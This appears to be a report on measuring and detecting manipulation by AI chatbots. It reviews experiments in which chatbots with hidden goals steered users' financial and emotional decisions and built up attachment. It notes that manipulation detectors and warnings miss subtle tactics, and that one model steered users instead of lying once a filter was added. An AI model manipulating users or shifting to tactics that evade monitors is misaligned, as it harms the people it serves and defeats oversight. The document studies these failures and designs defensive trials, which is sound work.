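|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Found the assistant helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
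| Found the assistant helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The neutral group shows why a comparison is necessary. More than a quarter of its financial decisions also ended in a switch to a harmful option, so an investigator who only counted bad decisions would have blamed manipulation for too many of them. The hidden goal added about 33 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, which would make it about 27.)

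Giving the assistant a list of tactics made it more noticeable but did not lead more people to harmful options. On this measure, any penalty for detection would therefore favor the assistant without the list. In the ebook experiment, by contrast, hiding the persuasion cut its influence by about half. But Sabour and colleagues had only about 39 people in each group, so the gap in noticing for financial decisions amounts to about six people. Nobody asked participants directly about hidden motives, so others may have noticed and not mentioned it.

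### Searching conversations for manipulation

Randomized trials are slow, but companies can check the conversations they already have for signs of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to search AI replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and attempts to turn people against others. They did this only for public policy, the subject on which they had checked the language model's accuracy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't.

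Yet on public policy, the two groups did not differ significantly in any belief or behavior. A company that went from the first figure to the second would have cut the replies it could flag by 71%, with no clear reduction in influence.

Individual cues didn't predict influence consistently either. People were less likely to move toward the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned other people or made the user doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because the user was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. But if appeals to guilt and fear really are less effective, a classifier that looks for them will catch tactics people already resist and may miss some of the more effective ones that users also miss.

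Some influence is visible only across several replies. In the ebook experiment, someone reading the flat descriptions of unsponsored books would find nothing to flag without comparing them with the descriptions of sponsored ones.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing detectors predict influence. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated a related belief before and after. In most conversations the model had a hidden goal, sometimes harmful and sometimes meant to help the user. The researchers scored each conversation with prompts from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion, and compared the scores with how much beliefs had changed. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, which is no better than chance. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, reached 0.14. The detectors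 might still be good at finding manipulative language, which most of them were designed to do.

Asking a language model to predict the change directly worked better. Four models were given the conversation and the person's starting belief, and their predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.38 to 0.46. The best model accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people. Its typical error was 20 points on a 100-point scale, so it couldn't reliably predict the change in any one user. Part of its accuracy may have come from the starting belief, because somebody who begins at 95 has little room to move up. Companies don't normally know a user's starting belief.

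Predictions may be more useful as averages. Over 1,000 conversations, random errors of 20 points would shrink to about 0.6 points. Consistent errors would remain, and these ranged from 1.3 points too low for GPT-4o to 2.8 points too high for Llama. When a company compares two versions of its chatbot, a consistent error cancels out only if it is the same for both. Llama's error was not constant, because it overestimated belief change more when the chatbot had a harmful goal.

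GPT-4o predicted changes in users' beliefs best when the chatbot had a harmful goal and personal information about the user. Shen and colleagues suggest that belief changes are easier to predict when the chatbot's strategy is easier to see. If so, prediction would work least well on the subtlest influence. But harmful goals also produced the largest changes in belief, and large changes may just be easier to predict.

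### Warning people during the conversation

A warning can alert users to a tactic they haven't noticed, but something else must identify the tactic first. Smith and colleagues tested warnings that cut the average belief change from 15.3 points to 3.3. These warnings were accurate because the chatbot had to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice.

The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text. Two of them labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's kappa with them was only 0.01 to 0.11. A commercial chatbot that learned its tactics in training would have no such plan to display, so nobody can yet reliably offer these warnings for it.

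Every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot, so the study can't show how often warnings would put people off good advice. Searching conversations for accusations would find little, because even with warnings on the screen, participants challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. About 40% of messages contained no pushback.

Warnings could also add to the pressure toward subtlety. They help users detect the tactics they flag, so a company that kept tuning its chatbot for engagement might end up with one that uses tactics the warnings miss. Similarly, the filter in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment led the model to steer users instead of lying to them.

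### Asking people later

A person who feels satisfied after a conversation may think differently once they see its results. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses "reflective endorsement" to mean whether people support what happened when they judge it by their later preferences. Their answer depends on when they are asked, because the morning after a late-night chat may be too early to notice a habit, and a year later they may have forgotten how it began.

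*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much hindsight can change a rating. Some chatbots were trained on immediate ratings and others on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account, such as whether a television had the resolution the buyer wanted. In the human study, people were about equally satisfied with both at first (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). After learning the outcome, they rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 2.65 and the other 3.71. After using the first, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% for the second.

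These people learned how their decisions had turned out. A delayed survey is much less informative when respondents never find out, as with the students who kept trusting an advisor because nobody showed them the correct answers. A useful survey therefore has to give people the facts they need to judge the advice, such as what an unbiased assistant would have recommended.

Another problem is that a chatbot can change the preferences people later use to judge it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly it sought a relationship, for example by expressing feelings and taking a personal interest in the user. Another 1,506 people talked with one of these chatbots only once.

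In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. But people who had the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in AI companionship after the month, with no detectable improvement in emotional or social health. A survey that measured only whether people wanted to continue would count that desire as approval, but the comparison with people who had a colder version shows that the chatbot partly created it.

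The most strongly relationship-seeking version put people off somewhat, while a moderate one produced the most attachment. Choosing the version users rate highest would therefore replace the most blatant version with one that people became more attached to. This resembles the prediction, although Kirk and colleagues did not measure whether people felt the chatbot was steering them.

Delayed surveys also lose respondents. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users answered a second survey about a year after the first. If 70% of those who answered had endorsed their use of the app, the true share among all 1,182 could have been anywhere from 26% to 89%, depending on what the others thought. People who quit in anger and people too absorbed to answer surveys could both be missing, and their absence would bias the result in opposite directions.

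### Auditing what the company rewarded

An auditor with access to a company's records can check how much weight the training objective gives to user approval, over what period the metric is measured, and whether complaints count against a reply. The auditor would then know which behavior the company rewards, but not what the model learned, since even an ordinary satisfaction score can teach manipulation, as it did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

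Old A/B tests are more informative because they are randomized, and the company has already paid for them. The company may have looked only at return visits, but an auditor could use the same groups to compare refunds, late-night use or cancellations six months later. This works only if the company recorded who saw which version and kept the groups separate for long enough, because later differences are hard to interpret once everyone gets the winning version.

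An auditor could use the same records to test the prediction directly, by asking a new group of people how manipulative the winning and losing versions from several years seem. If the winners consistently seemed less manipulative but influenced users about as much as the losers, that would be strong evidence that the tests had selected for subtlety. No company seems to have published such an analysis. It would be harder for training, which adjusts a model gradually and doesn't leave a neat list of rejected tactics.

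### When a check becomes a target

A model trained to pass any of these checks may learn to pass it without becoming less manipulative. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

A text classifier is easier to game than a comparison of outcomes, because a model can pass the classifier by changing its wording while the outcomes stay the same. Even if the measured outcomes improve, the harm may move to something nobody measured. It is therefore safer to measure several outcomes and occasionally change which ones are measured.

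The usual reply is to keep some measures out of training. The team that tunes the chatbot can train against one set of checks, while a separate team uses another set to find out whether the training worked. This is sound, but a company can still optimize for a measure that no model trains on, by testing many versions and releasing one that passes. If a manipulative version has a 5% chance of passing a check by luck and the company tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The separate team should therefore limit how often it runs the check and count every failed attempt as well as the final pass.

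Keeping measures out of training may mean giving up improvements to the chatbot. Liang and colleagues got better results by training on hindsight. One compromise is to train on simulated outcomes, as they did, and save surveys of real users for checking the result.

### A trial for one companion app

To find out whether its companion app's replies to goodbyes keep people chatting longer than they would like, a company could randomly assign half of the app's adult users to the current replies and half to replies that say a warm goodbye and let them leave, unlike the curt goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment.

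Each user would keep the same version for at least a month, since attachment builds up over many conversations. The app would analyze new and long-standing users separately, because they may respond differently. It would tell users that it was comparing versions but wouldn't explain how they differed until the end. Nobody would face a tactic they would otherwise have avoided, because everyone already gets the current replies.

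| Measure after a month | Source |
|---|---|
| Total time in the app, and time spent after saying goodbye | App records |
| Sleep and time spent with other people | Survey |
| Enjoyment of the chats, and sadness when they end | Survey |
| Whether users would choose to spend that much time again | Survey that shows them their own figures |
| Which version users pick once the app has explained both | App records |
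| Whether users felt that the app tried to stop them leaving | Last survey question |

The question about noticing comes last in the survey so that it doesn't make people suspicious while they answer the others. The app explains the two versions only after that. The app could also check who is still using it a month later, as researchers did in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared Replika with word games. A group with no chatbot would show whether even the better version helps people.

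An 80% chance of detecting a fall in endorsement from 60% to 55% would require about 1,530 survey answers for each version. If 37% of users answered, the app's developer would have to invite about 4,100 people per version. The survey should go to everyone assigned at the start, including people who have deleted the app. If response rates differ between the groups, the developer should report how much the missing answers could change the result.

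An average can hide serious harm to a few users. Suppose the current replies lower endorsement by 20 percentage points, but only among the 2% of users who are most attached. The overall average would fall by 0.4 points, and the developer would need about 235,000 answers per version to detect the drop. If the developer identified these users before the trial and analyzed them separately, it would need only about 95 of their answers per version. Roughly 4,750 users per version would include enough attached users, if all of those attached users replied. The developer should therefore decide in advance which groups to examine, such as the heaviest users and people who have told the chatbot they are lonely.

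Complaints during the trial should go to people who don't tune the chatbot. These investigators would record which version the user had, look for the same behavior in conversations with users who didn't complain, and find its cause. The company would change the model only after this investigation, and it would not subtract complaints from the chatbot's score.

If complaints fell after the change, the app's developer would repeat the trial with the new replies. If the differences in time and endorsement have disappeared, the new replies are probably less manipulative. If the differences remain but fewer people say the app tried to stop them leaving, the influence has become subtler. If the differences remain and as many people say this as before, users still notice the influence but complain about it less.
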